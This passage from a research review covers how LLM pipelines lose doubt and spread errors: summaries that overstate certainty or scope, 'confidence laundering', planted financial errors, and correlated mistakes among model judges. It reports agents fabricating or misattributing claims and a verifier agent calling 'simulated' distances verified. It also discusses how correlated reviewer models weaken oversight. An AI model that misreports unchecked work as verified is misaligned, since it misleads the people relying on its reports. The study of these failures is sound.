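Distortion was less common in whole documents, but it tilted more strongly toward greater certainty. When the original five models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 research abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the findings that could be matched between the two texts. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full X-ray findings, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. No human annotators checked this version of the method, so these figures are more tentative. The matching may also miss lost doubt when a summary leaves out a separate caveat,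 such as "The sample was small", but keeps the wording of the finding.

A finding in a pipeline goes through more than one rewrite, so the researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. With scientific findings, most of the distortion happened in the first round. With X-ray findings, it kept growing toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed flat.

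If every round had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence and nothing weakened it again, the share of strengthened sentences after five rounds would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The actual share was 40%, so the losses accumulated more slowly. X-ray reports may lose certainty markers gradually because they start with so many, at 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. The experiment repeated the same instruction each time, whereas a real pipeline has separate steps for notes, a draft and a summary, so its distortion could be higher or lower.

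Belem and colleagues tested whether instructions could stop models from changing the certainty of findings in the scientific tasks. They added three, one after another: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content and don't change the certainty. Together, these reduced the share of findings whose certainty changed from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The last instruction made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. A report written with these instructions might no longer sound too sure on average, but about two in five of its findings would still sound more or less certain than their source.

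### Summaries that keep the hedge but widen the claim

A summary can also overstate a finding without making it sound more certain. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of research abstracts and medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("the drug helps patients"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

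For example, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for that group, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Across all the abstracts, none of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the originals. Asking for a summary without inaccuracies increased the number for most models. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

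The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', although that doesn't mean five times as many summaries had one. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

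Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, and some of the changes they counted are minor. One original paper reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed this to "does not significantly increase", which many readers would take to mean the same thing. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025.

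Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". "The findings suggest that the drug is safe for young people" sounds cautious even when it leaves out that the trial lasted only 26 weeks. A program that checked only for missing hedges would not flag it, so preserving a source's doubt means preserving the limits of its claims as well as its hedges.

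The two studies disagree about whether lowering a model's temperature helps. Temperature controls how random the output is, and setting it to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely token, which is what a temperature of zero does, increased certainty distortion. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right, and a temperature of zero may help preserve a claim's scope but not its certainty.

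### When another model reads the summary

In a pipeline, a summary usually goes to another model. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested how well a model could classify 74 long Japanese medical videos as real or fake from their titles, descriptions and transcripts. One author had labelled 64 of them fake and ten real. The model mistook one fake video for a real one when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries written by another model.

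Summarising cut the frequency of conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe" and "I wonder", by about 80%. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became more common, though by much less. The text also became more formal in other ways, with a larger share of institutional and technical terms. Words expressing certainty became less common too, so the text didn't simply become more certain. The researchers suggest that the summaries made fake videos look more coherent and authoritative.

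The study doesn't show that losing the hedges caused the mistakes. Another version kept selected sentences in their original wording and had no significant change in hedging, yet the classifier still missed nine fake videos. Many conversational hedges may also be habits of speech rather than signs of doubt. Accuracy is a poor guide here because so few of the videos were real. Calling every video fake would have been right 86.5% of the time, not far below the 90.5% the model achieved with full transcripts. The rise from one missed fake to 32 is still very large, and suggests that a reviewer model may have difficulty recognising a bad source from a tidy summary.

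### Confidence laundering

In all these cases, the source expressed doubt and a model removed or changed it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about a model's uncertainty that never appears in its written output.

Suppose an agent must choose between three search queries. Before choosing, it has some probability $\pi(q)$ for each query $q$, and the search tool accepts only one. In one state, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another, they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If $\Phi$ stands for picking the most likely query, then

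$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) = q_1$$

The next step receives the same query in both cases, so it can't tell a firm choice from a near-tie. The loss can be expressed as entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{q}\pi(q)\log\pi(q)$$

With natural logarithms, the first state has an entropy of 0.23 and the second 1.10, almost the maximum for three options. After the choice, both entropies are 0. Any score that the next step calculates from the query alone must also be the same for both states.

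Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. A shaky decision turns into a well-formed query, database entry or fluent answer, and later steps rely on it more than they should because it looks ready to use. In one of their illustrations, an agent is asked where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next step receives no sign that the question was ambiguous.

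Similarly, a note from a single research run may state that the battery factory "opens in 2027" whether or not further runs would find the same date.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a step that relies on the output alone. A reviewer with its own search tool can find new evidence that 2027 is wrong without knowing how unsure the researcher model was. The output also doesn't always have to be a single choice. Although a search tool needs one query at a time, a note can give the opening date as "2027, possibly 2028".

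The researchers tested how much doubt different handoffs preserve. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, use web search to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several pages. The model answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question uncertain if their meanings varied widely. They then tested how well a predictor could identify the uncertain questions from the information that the next step might receive.

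| What the next step receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The final answer alone gave little indication of whether the model would have answered differently on another run. A written description helped considerably, and the model's internal state (the numbers it computes while producing its answer) helped most.

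The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a breakdown of 600 questions, about 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the same definition applied here, labelling every question highly uncertain would have been as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the numerical score.

The researchers also argue that a single number can't carry enough information about doubt, but this experiment can't establish that. The "uncertain" label comes from how spread out the 20 answers were, so passing on that one measure of spread would identify the uncertain questions almost perfectly. The poor result for the numerical score therefore shows only that this particular score was weak. A better argument against single numbers is that they don't show why a finding is doubtful, which matters because an ambiguous question needs clarification, while thin evidence needs another search.

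The test also measured instability rather than error, so a mistake the model made consistently counted as certainty. Shi and colleagues report that several models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but give few details of that comparison. The main experiment didn't test whether a later agent would make better decisions with the extra information.

The proposed remedy is to attach "latent uncertainty" to each handoff, meaning the part of the model's internal state that reflects its doubt. The simplest version converts this into a risk score, a richer one converts it into a few vectors that the next model receives with its input, and the fullest passes on part of the internal state directly. The next model could then decide whether to continue, check, search again or ask for clarification.

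The experiment supports the idea that a small model's internal state contains information about doubt that its answers don't. It has not yet been demonstrated that passing this information on would stop errors from building up in a pipeline. The richer versions also need access to the models' internals and models that can use each other's states, so they are hard to use in systems built on closed models from different companies. Even where they work, the last model still has to put the doubt into words for a human reader.

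### How to write doubt so that it survives

Most systems will therefore have to rely on written notes, at least for now. The wording of those notes matters because later agents act on it. In tests of five models, *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents responded to how confident a stored note sounded rather than to where it came from.

Kwon's follow-up to *FACTWASH*, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), tested whether doubt survives better in some note formats than in others. In a small pilot, a checker asked the model to restore qualifications it had left out of its notes. The model did so in eight of ten cases, usually in brackets, but the next compression removed the additions, so the final result never changed.

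Kwon then wrote 60 claims as notes, each in two versions with the same content. One version put the source and its reliability in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model compressed each note and seven others to a total of 25 or 12 words, and a reader model judged whether the result presented the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

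With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then published a prediction and a rule for judging it, repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and found almost the same difference between labels and brackets, 15.6 percentage points.

At the 25-word limit, Haiku presented the claim as plain fact in 28% of cases with brackets and 11% with labels. It left out the claim about equally often with either format. Labels therefore mainly reduced the worse error, since a rumour stated as fact can mislead readers in a way that a missing claim can't.

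Making the bracketed note longer didn't help. Writing the qualification as a full sentence helped Haiku but made almost no difference to Sonnet, so the best format may depend on the model. All the results come from extreme compression by two models from one company, and Kwon doesn't claim an effect at looser limits. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim in about 70% of cases.

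The labels worked worst when sources disagreed. For example, the sales team said the Helsinki office was responsible for a client, but the account plan listed Berlin. A form with one line for the source has no natural place for both sources. Deep research agents often read several sources on the same point, so they would need a format with room for conflicting sources, which Kwon has not yet tested.

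## How an error travels from an early step to the finished report

Rewriting can remove justified doubts about a finding and make a false finding harder to recognise. A wrong number in a researcher's notes may become part of a calculation, then an explanation, and finally a recommendation.

### How one false figure becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate this with a figure for Boeing. A researcher agent reports that the company's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. A writer agent turns this into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" and adds a cause, supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, finds the report consistent and approves it.

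One error has become three claims, and only the cost figure corresponds directly to a line in the company's accounts. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs actually fell by about 4%, and the sentence about headwinds explains an increase that never happened, even though it is as fluent and specific as a correct one would be.

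Errors can also build on each other within a single answer. A model may support a wrong answer with a claim that it would identify as false if asked about it separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote questions that models often answered incorrectly, adding a false claim to justify the answer. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of them as wrong, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 70B 94%.

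Zhao and colleagues found almost no such effect in their biography experiment, but a growth rate depends on the figures used to calculate it far more than one sentence of a biography depends on another. So errors probably spread most in the analytical parts of a report.

### What happened to 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar tested their four-agent pipeline on 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about company filings with expert answers. After the researcher agent had extracted figures, a program altered two or three of them per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it seems to be an illustration rather than one of the planted errors. The altered notes then went to the analyst, to a writer that produced 300 to 500 words, and to the reviewer.

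After each step, GPT-4o and a program separately looked for the planted errors. GPT-4o had no sources and had to judge whether a claim was plausible, while the program compared the numbers with reference values. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each detected.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Number matching | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
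| Analyst's text | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's draft | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewed report | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations. By the end, 82 errors (23.7%) had got past both checkers. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline itself makes errors invisible, because each step destroys information that a checker would need.

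Part of the decline may be harmless. A writer with only 300 to 500 words leaves out many figures, and a checker can't detect an error that is no longer in the text. Singh and Pawar measured this in a later experiment that used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o mini. Without any checks, 92.2% of the planted errors were still in the analyst's text, but only 65.9% were in the writer's draft and 60.7% in the final report. If GPT-4o mini dropped figures at a similar rate, many of the 82 "undetected" errors were no longer in the text, and the checkers were better at finding the remaining ones than the table suggests.

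A stronger model judge catches more errors but still misses some. The researchers gave the altered notes to four other models, which detected between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5 397B) of the errors. All four did best on percentages, because adding several points to a percentage often makes it absurd. They detected only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can't detect that $71.2 billion should be $63.1 billion if both are plausible for a company of that size. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these judges, so a model could have scored well partly by flagging correct notes too.

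### Checks at each handoff

The Gemini experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one had a number-matching check after the last agent, and one had the same kind of check at each of the three handoffs. The handoff checks marked any wrong number and added a correction with an instruction for the next agent to use it.

| | No check | Final check | Check at each handoff |
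|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Reports started with an average of about 2.5 planted errors. On average, 1.5 remained in reports with no checks, 1.4 in those with a final check, and 0.4 in those with checks at each handoff. The remaining errors were somewhat concentrated in particular reports. If each error had survived independently, about 11% of the unchecked reports would have had no errors left, but 18.6% had none.

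Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies its work at all. Their experiment can't support this, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The reports it examined came from the same process as the unchecked ones and went out unchanged, so the 2.3-point difference between the two groups is probably just variation between runs. The experiment does show that correcting errors early is much better than not correcting them, but it provides little evidence about correcting them late.

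Detecting errors late seems feasible, since number matching found 67.1% of the planted errors in the first experiment's reviewed reports. Correcting them takes more work at that stage. In the Boeing report, it would mean replacing the cost figure, recalculating the growth rate and removing the explanation for a rise that didn't happen. A final agent with access to the sources could make all three changes, but it might miss one.

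Two other systems let a late check change the report. In the planted-document experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an extra agent searched for evidence on each claim in a finished report and revised the text. The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%, even though the agent's search results could include the same misleading documents. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers and fact-checks its own reports before delivery. The fact-check found 9 to 25 problems in each first draft, most of them minor. One draft recommended a change that none of the underlying reviews had suggested, and the system replaced the sentence. Late correction can remove many errors, but neither study compares it with correction at every handoff.

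### What the checks compared the numbers with

The benefit of a check also depends on what it compares values against. For the handoff checks, Singh and Pawar mention only "reference values" and a tolerance of 2%. For the number matching in the first experiment, they list FinanceBench's answers, the passages supplied as evidence for those answers, and the researcher agent's notes from before the program altered them.

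If the handoff checks used the same references, they had a correct copy of the figures that the program had changed, which no real pipeline has. The 16.2% would then measure what handoff checks can achieve when the right numbers are already known. A check in ordinary use would have to find the figure in the filing again, and could misread it just as the researcher agent might.

Checking a text against an unreliable reference can give false reassurance. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an example from its own preparation. One AI assistant drafted an appendix with invented identifiers and a wrong count, so a stronger model wrote a replacement, which appeared to be correct. But the checks relied on derived documents, including the project's lab book, which was itself a compilation, so a text could match it and still misreport the data. When the results were later extracted again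 from the original files, they showed discrepancies in the accepted account as well.

Number matching also leaves many claims unchecked. For example, the claim that supply chain disruptions raised Boeing's costs has no reference value to match. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checking handoffs against fixed rules, similarly acknowledges that its checks can reject only errors that break a rule someone has written into the system. Small errors can also go undetected, since a number that is 1% wrong would pass a check with a 2% tolerance.

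### Why more accurate reports got lower ratings

The reports with handoff checks had the lowest quality rating, at 3.93. Those with only a final check scored 4.44, although they contained 3.6 times as many planted errors.

Singh and Pawar attribute the lower rating to how they measured quality. Their evaluator scored internal consistency and didn't have the correct figures, so it could lower a report's score for gaps but couldn't raise it for accuracy. The handoff checks intervened 266 times, but in 87 of these cases a later agent deleted the incorrect figure instead of replacing it with the correction, which left a gap in the analysis. False alarms can't explain the lower rating, because only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

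This explanation is plausible, but the size of the penalty is uncertain. The final check changed nothing in the reports, yet the checked reports scored 0.28 points higher than the unchecked ones. That difference must come from chance variation in the reports or the ratings, so some of the 0.51-point penalty could also be chance. The penalty is 0.23 points when measured against the unchecked reports.

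Even so, accuracy clearly didn't raise the ratings. Like the evaluator, a reader without the filings may prefer a smooth report with a false figure to an uneven one where a check has removed that figure.

### Calculating how many errors survive

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting survival. If $s_k$ is the probability that an error escapes the check at handoff $k$, then in a chain of $n$ agents

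$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k$$

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these miss rates gives a predicted 10.6% of errors surviving, whereas the measured figure was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to numbers that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them, but the miss rates already include those errors.

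The more likely problem is that multiplication treats the checks as independent, when they mostly caught the same errors. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. The remaining 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the predicted share. A program that fails to recognise a number at one handoff will often fail to recognise it at the next. *Maat* warns against multiplying the reliability of successive steps for the related reason that later agents reuse the output of earlier ones.

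The measured survival was still below 23.1%, because some errors that escaped every check later dropped out of the text. The formula leaves out both this effect and the overlap between checks. Ignoring the overlap makes the prediction too low, and ignoring the dropped errors makes it too high, so the two partly cancel out.

Wrong numbers are harder to match once they are in prose, but the escape rates also make the difficulty look much greater than it is. Singh and Pawar describe errors in prose as nearly irreversible because 89.3% escaped the third check. That percentage appears to count all 346 planted errors, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6% remained in the writer's draft, and the third check caught 10.7% of the original total, or about 43% of those remaining. By the same calculation, the second check caught about 74% of the errors still present. The advice to start with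 the first handoff still holds, since the check there caught nearly every error that any of the checks caught.

### Errors in working deep research agents

Planted errors help researchers study what happens to a mistake, but not how often agents make one. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined how often six deep research agents make mistakes by reconstructing the steps visible in their interfaces. They chose the 100 queries in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, to provoke errors. Seventy-five are the queries from existing benchmarks on which two other agents did worst. For the other 25, the researchers changed a detail in an answerable question, such as a date, so that it had no answer.

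The agents' plans were split into single actions, and their summaries and reports into single claims. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it, even if the claim was true. It counted as misattributed if the cited source didn't support it but another retrieved page did. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Planned actions built on earlier errors | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
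|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 28 | 28 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible | 24 | 8 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 80 |

Fabricated and misattributed claims together made up between 22% and 32% of all claims. Ordinary queries should produce lower rates, because the researchers chose difficult ones. The automatic checker may also have flagged some claims by mistake. It was right 95.2% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% of the time on a harder one about science.

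The last column shows how well the agents recognised that a question had no answer. Gemini attempted all 25 unanswerable questions. Salesforce declined 80% of them, but it also declined 80% of all the questions in this part of the test, so its refusals didn't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The overall refusal rates imply that Gemini declined seven questions, all of them answerable. Perplexity declined 13 answerable questions and only eight unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI (seven against four) and Qwen (18 against 12) declined more unanswerable questions than answerable ones. There were only 25 questions of each kind, so small differences mean little, but for most of these agents a refusal was a poor sign that the question had no answer.

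### Why a low propagation rate is compatible with high survival

In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were built on an earlier error. This may seem to contradict the finance experiment, in which 60.7% of planted errors reached the final report when there were no checks. But the two figures measure different things. Zhan and colleagues calculate

$$\text{propagation rate} = \frac{\text{planned actions built on earlier errors}}{\text{all planned actions}}$$

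whereas Singh and Pawar calculate

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{planted errors still in the report}}{\text{all planted errors}}$$

Suppose an agent researching the battery factory plans 200 actions and makes five false claims in its early summaries, including a wrong opening year. Two later searches rely on that year, for example by looking for suppliers that plan to expand before it, so the propagation rate is 2/200, or 1%. If all five false claims appear in the report, the survival rate is 100%. The other four went directly from the summaries to the report without affecting any search.

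Zhan and colleagues also linked errors by testing whether earlier false claims implied later ones. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the research, well above the 33% expected if these errors were spread evenly. The researchers take this as a reason to correct errors early. However, more steps follow an early error, so some excess would appear even if early and late errors were equally likely to spread at each step. Two linked claims may also come from the same misleading page.

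In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, a misleading document did more harm the later it arrived. Agents adopted its false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it was available from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that receives the document last has no time to find evidence against it. An early error is therefore most dangerous when later steps build on it without rechecking the evidence, while a late one may go straight into the report.

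Agents don't always use later searches to correct early errors. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far fewer passages from later searches, even when the pages they retrieved were becoming more relevant. The agents also favoured repeated information. When the researchers compared groups of similar passages that were nearly equal in relevance, agents had ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. A claim that appears early and on many pages thus has an advantage over a later correction that appears on only one. The comparison probably exaggerates the preference for repetition, because it counts a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, and large groups contain more passages.

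### Whether errors grow, persist or disappear

Whether an error grows, persists or disappears along a chain depends largely on whether later steps can recognise it. Most of the planted financial errors persisted when left unchecked, and many of the others probably disappeared only because the writer left out the figures. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) also found that a false claim planted in the first agent's instructions spread step by step through chains of agents. In both experiments, later agents had little reason to doubt what they received.

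In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), later models improved on earlier ones. The researchers had chains of two or three models write about ten well-known topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. Each text received a score from 0 to 1, with a lower score meaning that known facts better supported its claims. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last.

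The researchers' separate measure of accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Their analysis of individual claims suggests why. Of the changes they tracked between one text and the next, 35% were corrections, 19% made a false claim less wrong, 21% left a false claim as it was, and 7% made one worse. Another 11% were deletions, and in about 4% the next model distorted or removed a true claim.

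Some of the improvement in the score comes from the order of the models. The averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, so the last text may have scored better partly because Llama generally does. In separate tests with different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with the model's average of about 0.42 when it wrote first. Writing last therefore improved GPT-5.3's score by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 improvement in the main test. Accuracy in the chains that ended with GPT-5.3 was about 0.79, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

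These results probably differ from the finance experiment mainly because models learn about photosynthesis in training, so a later model can recognise a mistake without any sources. It is much less likely to remember an exact figure from a particular company's filing, and the analyst agent had instructions to work only from the researcher's notes. Reports often contain recent or obscure facts of this kind, so the finance experiment is probably the better guide to what happens when later steps can't consult the sources.

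*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. The error that led to the failure typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. Evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

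An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. These figures make recovery look rarer than it is, because runs in which an agent corrected its mistake would often have succeeded and so wouldn't be in the sample. A language model annotated the records, and the researchers had no human annotations of the same records for comparison.

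Early agreement may make corrections less effective. In the agent debates studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that reached consensus prematurely were about 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction, although they did so in only 16.5% of such cases.

Using several agents seems to raise overall error rates modestly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent, and designs that included verification did better. This ratio is based on failed tasks, so a wrong cost figure counts the same whether it stays in one table or leads to a wrong recommendation.

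## When agreement between agents is evidence and when it is not

A system with several agents seems to have a safeguard against such errors, because the agents can confirm each other's findings. Suppose five researcher models each return a note that the battery factory will open in 2027. A writer model may sum these up as "multiple sources confirm a 2027 opening", or give the date in five different sections. Either makes the report sound more certain than a single mention would. The added confidence is justified if the agents found the date independently, but not if all five read articles based on the same press release.

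### Five agents, one answer

The difference is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the factory will open before 2028. Assume that yes and no are equally likely before any research, and that each agent is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. An agent is then four times as likely to answer yes when the correct answer is yes (0.8) as when it is no (0.2).

If the agents' errors are independent, these ratios multiply. Five matching answers give odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1:

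$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{five yes answers}) = \frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5 + 0.2^5} = \frac{1024}{1025} \approx 99.9\%$$

If all five agents repeat one source that is right 80% of the time, the first answer determines the other four, so they add no evidence. The probability that the answer is correct stays at 80%.

The gap is wider for surprising claims. If yes had a 10% chance of being right at the outset, five independent yes answers would raise it to 99%, but five copies of one source would raise it to only 31%. With the copies, a reader should still think the claim is probably false, however often the report repeats it.

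Agreement among agents that read the same source can still help rule out misreadings, but it can raise confidence only as far as the source's reliability. Suppose an article has a 90% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and each agent has a 90% chance of reading it correctly. One agent's answer is then right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because misreading a wrong article gives the right answer). If five agents misread independently and all agree, they have almost certainly read the article correctly, but their answer is still only 90% likely to be right.

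### The effective number of opinions

Most cases lie between full independence and pure repetition. A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of independent opinions:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two. $\rho$ is 0 if one agent's error makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Adding more agents hardly helps, because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.7 here.

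The formula comes from comparing variances. If each agent is right with probability $a$, the share of $n$ independent agents that are wrong has a variance of $a(1-a)/n$. Correlation multiplies this by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, which gives the same variance as a smaller group of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ independent agents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the derivation assumes that all agents are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. They also warn that the result doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

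It also doesn't determine how far to trust a unanimous answer. Suppose that the five agents, each 80% accurate, all copy one source in 60% of cases and work independently in the other 40%. The correlation is then 0.6, and treating the agents as 1.5 independent opinions would make a unanimous answer about 88% likely to be right, but the actual figure is 84%. Copying agents are always unanimous, while independent agents would be unanimous only a third of the time, so perfect agreement can be a reason to suspect a shared source. In this example, it raises the probability of copying from 60% to 82%.

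### How often different models make the same mistake

Even agents that read different sources may share errors if they run on the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimation questions. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. At those correlations, five runs of one model are worth about 1.1 independent opinions, and five different models about 1.5. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the errors that remained in individual runs were almost uncorrelated, so repeating a model cancels out only its random errors.

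A model's agreement with itself can be nearly useless as evidence that its answer to a hard question is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, the majority answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% across all the questions.

Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors,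 but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A reviewer model from another company may therefore approve a mistake because it would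 have made the same one.

Tests with 2026 models support this. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three newest models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Group of judges | Mean accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
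| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding independent judges is useful only if their opinions are good enough. The three newest models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was the most accurate. Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of independent judges and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the combined vote was still less accurate than that of the three newest models alone.

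Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the correlation, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that some of the strongest agreement on supposedly wrong answers came from flawed questions. The effect is proportionally larger for more accurate models, as it is with apparent overconfidence.

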